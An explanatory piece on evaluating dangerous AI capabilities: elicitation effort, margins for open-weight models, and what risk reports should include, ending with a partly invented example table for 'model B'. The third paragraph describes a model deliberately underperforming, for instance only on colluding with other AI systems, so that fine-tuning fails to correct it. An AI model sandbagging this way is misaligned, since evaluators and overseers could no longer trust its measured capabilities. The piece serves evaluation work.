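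Google DeepMind warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so its own progress in speeding up that research is useful evidence. An evaluation team with one week might get more out of a model than a lone amateur would, but not more than a criminal group with six months.

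The bound also weakens over time as elicitation techniques improve, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation. This works while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond if its capabilities become dangerous. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and no evaluation team can match the whole research community. A model with open weights therefore needs a larger margin, based on forecasts of future elicitation.

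These arguments concern human attackers, so they don't cover a model that deliberately underperforms. Fine-tuning can correct deliberate underperformance, but only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split evenly between training and testing. If the model underperforms only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, fine-tuning may never correct the behaviour. Even a model that isn't underperforming deliberately may score below its ability if it is trained to imitate human demonstrations, because the best strategy for a model can differ from a person's. For example, in one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

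If evaluators can't rule out deliberate underperformance, OpenAI's framework calls for a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it tried.

### What a report should contain

Anthropic requires its periodic risk reports to include evaluation results, threat models, safeguards and the reasoning behind its conclusions. Outside reviewers who assess a report must also state where they disagree with its main claims. These requirements cover most of what a reader needs to follow the decision, but they don't call for a separate score from each evaluation team or for how much effort each team spent. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a result of 40% came from four teams that agreed or from teams whose scores ranged from 28% to 52%.

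The table sets out a fuller report for model B. The effort, the margin and the repeat result are invented.

| Item | Entry for model B |
|---|---|
| Attacker and access | A well-resourced criminal group using the model through an online service, over the next six months |
| Each team's score | 28%, 40%, 40%, 52% |
| Spread between teams | Standard deviation of 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 29 |
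| Effort | Two engineers for five days and $10,000 of computing per team; team 4's score was still rising when it stopped |
| Interaction | Teams 2 and 4 scored B 3 points higher than the averages predict, and teams 1 and 3 scored it 3 points lower |
| Decision rule, fixed beforehand | Count the model as above the threshold if the best team's score plus 6 points reaches 50%. The best team repeats its test once on new tasks, and the second score replaces the first |
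| Repeat by team 4 | 49% |
| Decision | 49 + 6 = 55%, so the safeguards apply |

The report should give the interaction between team and model for every model, since a team whose methods suit one model well could push only that model's score over the threshold. It should also list faults, refusals and suspected cheating by team, with the score before and after any correction.

Allowing only one repeat prevents a developer from asking for more until the score falls low enough. Fixing the rule in advance also makes disagreements easier to follow, because a critic who thinks 6 points is too small a margin can put in a different number and see whether the decision changes. For model B, any margin of 1 point or more gives the same decision.
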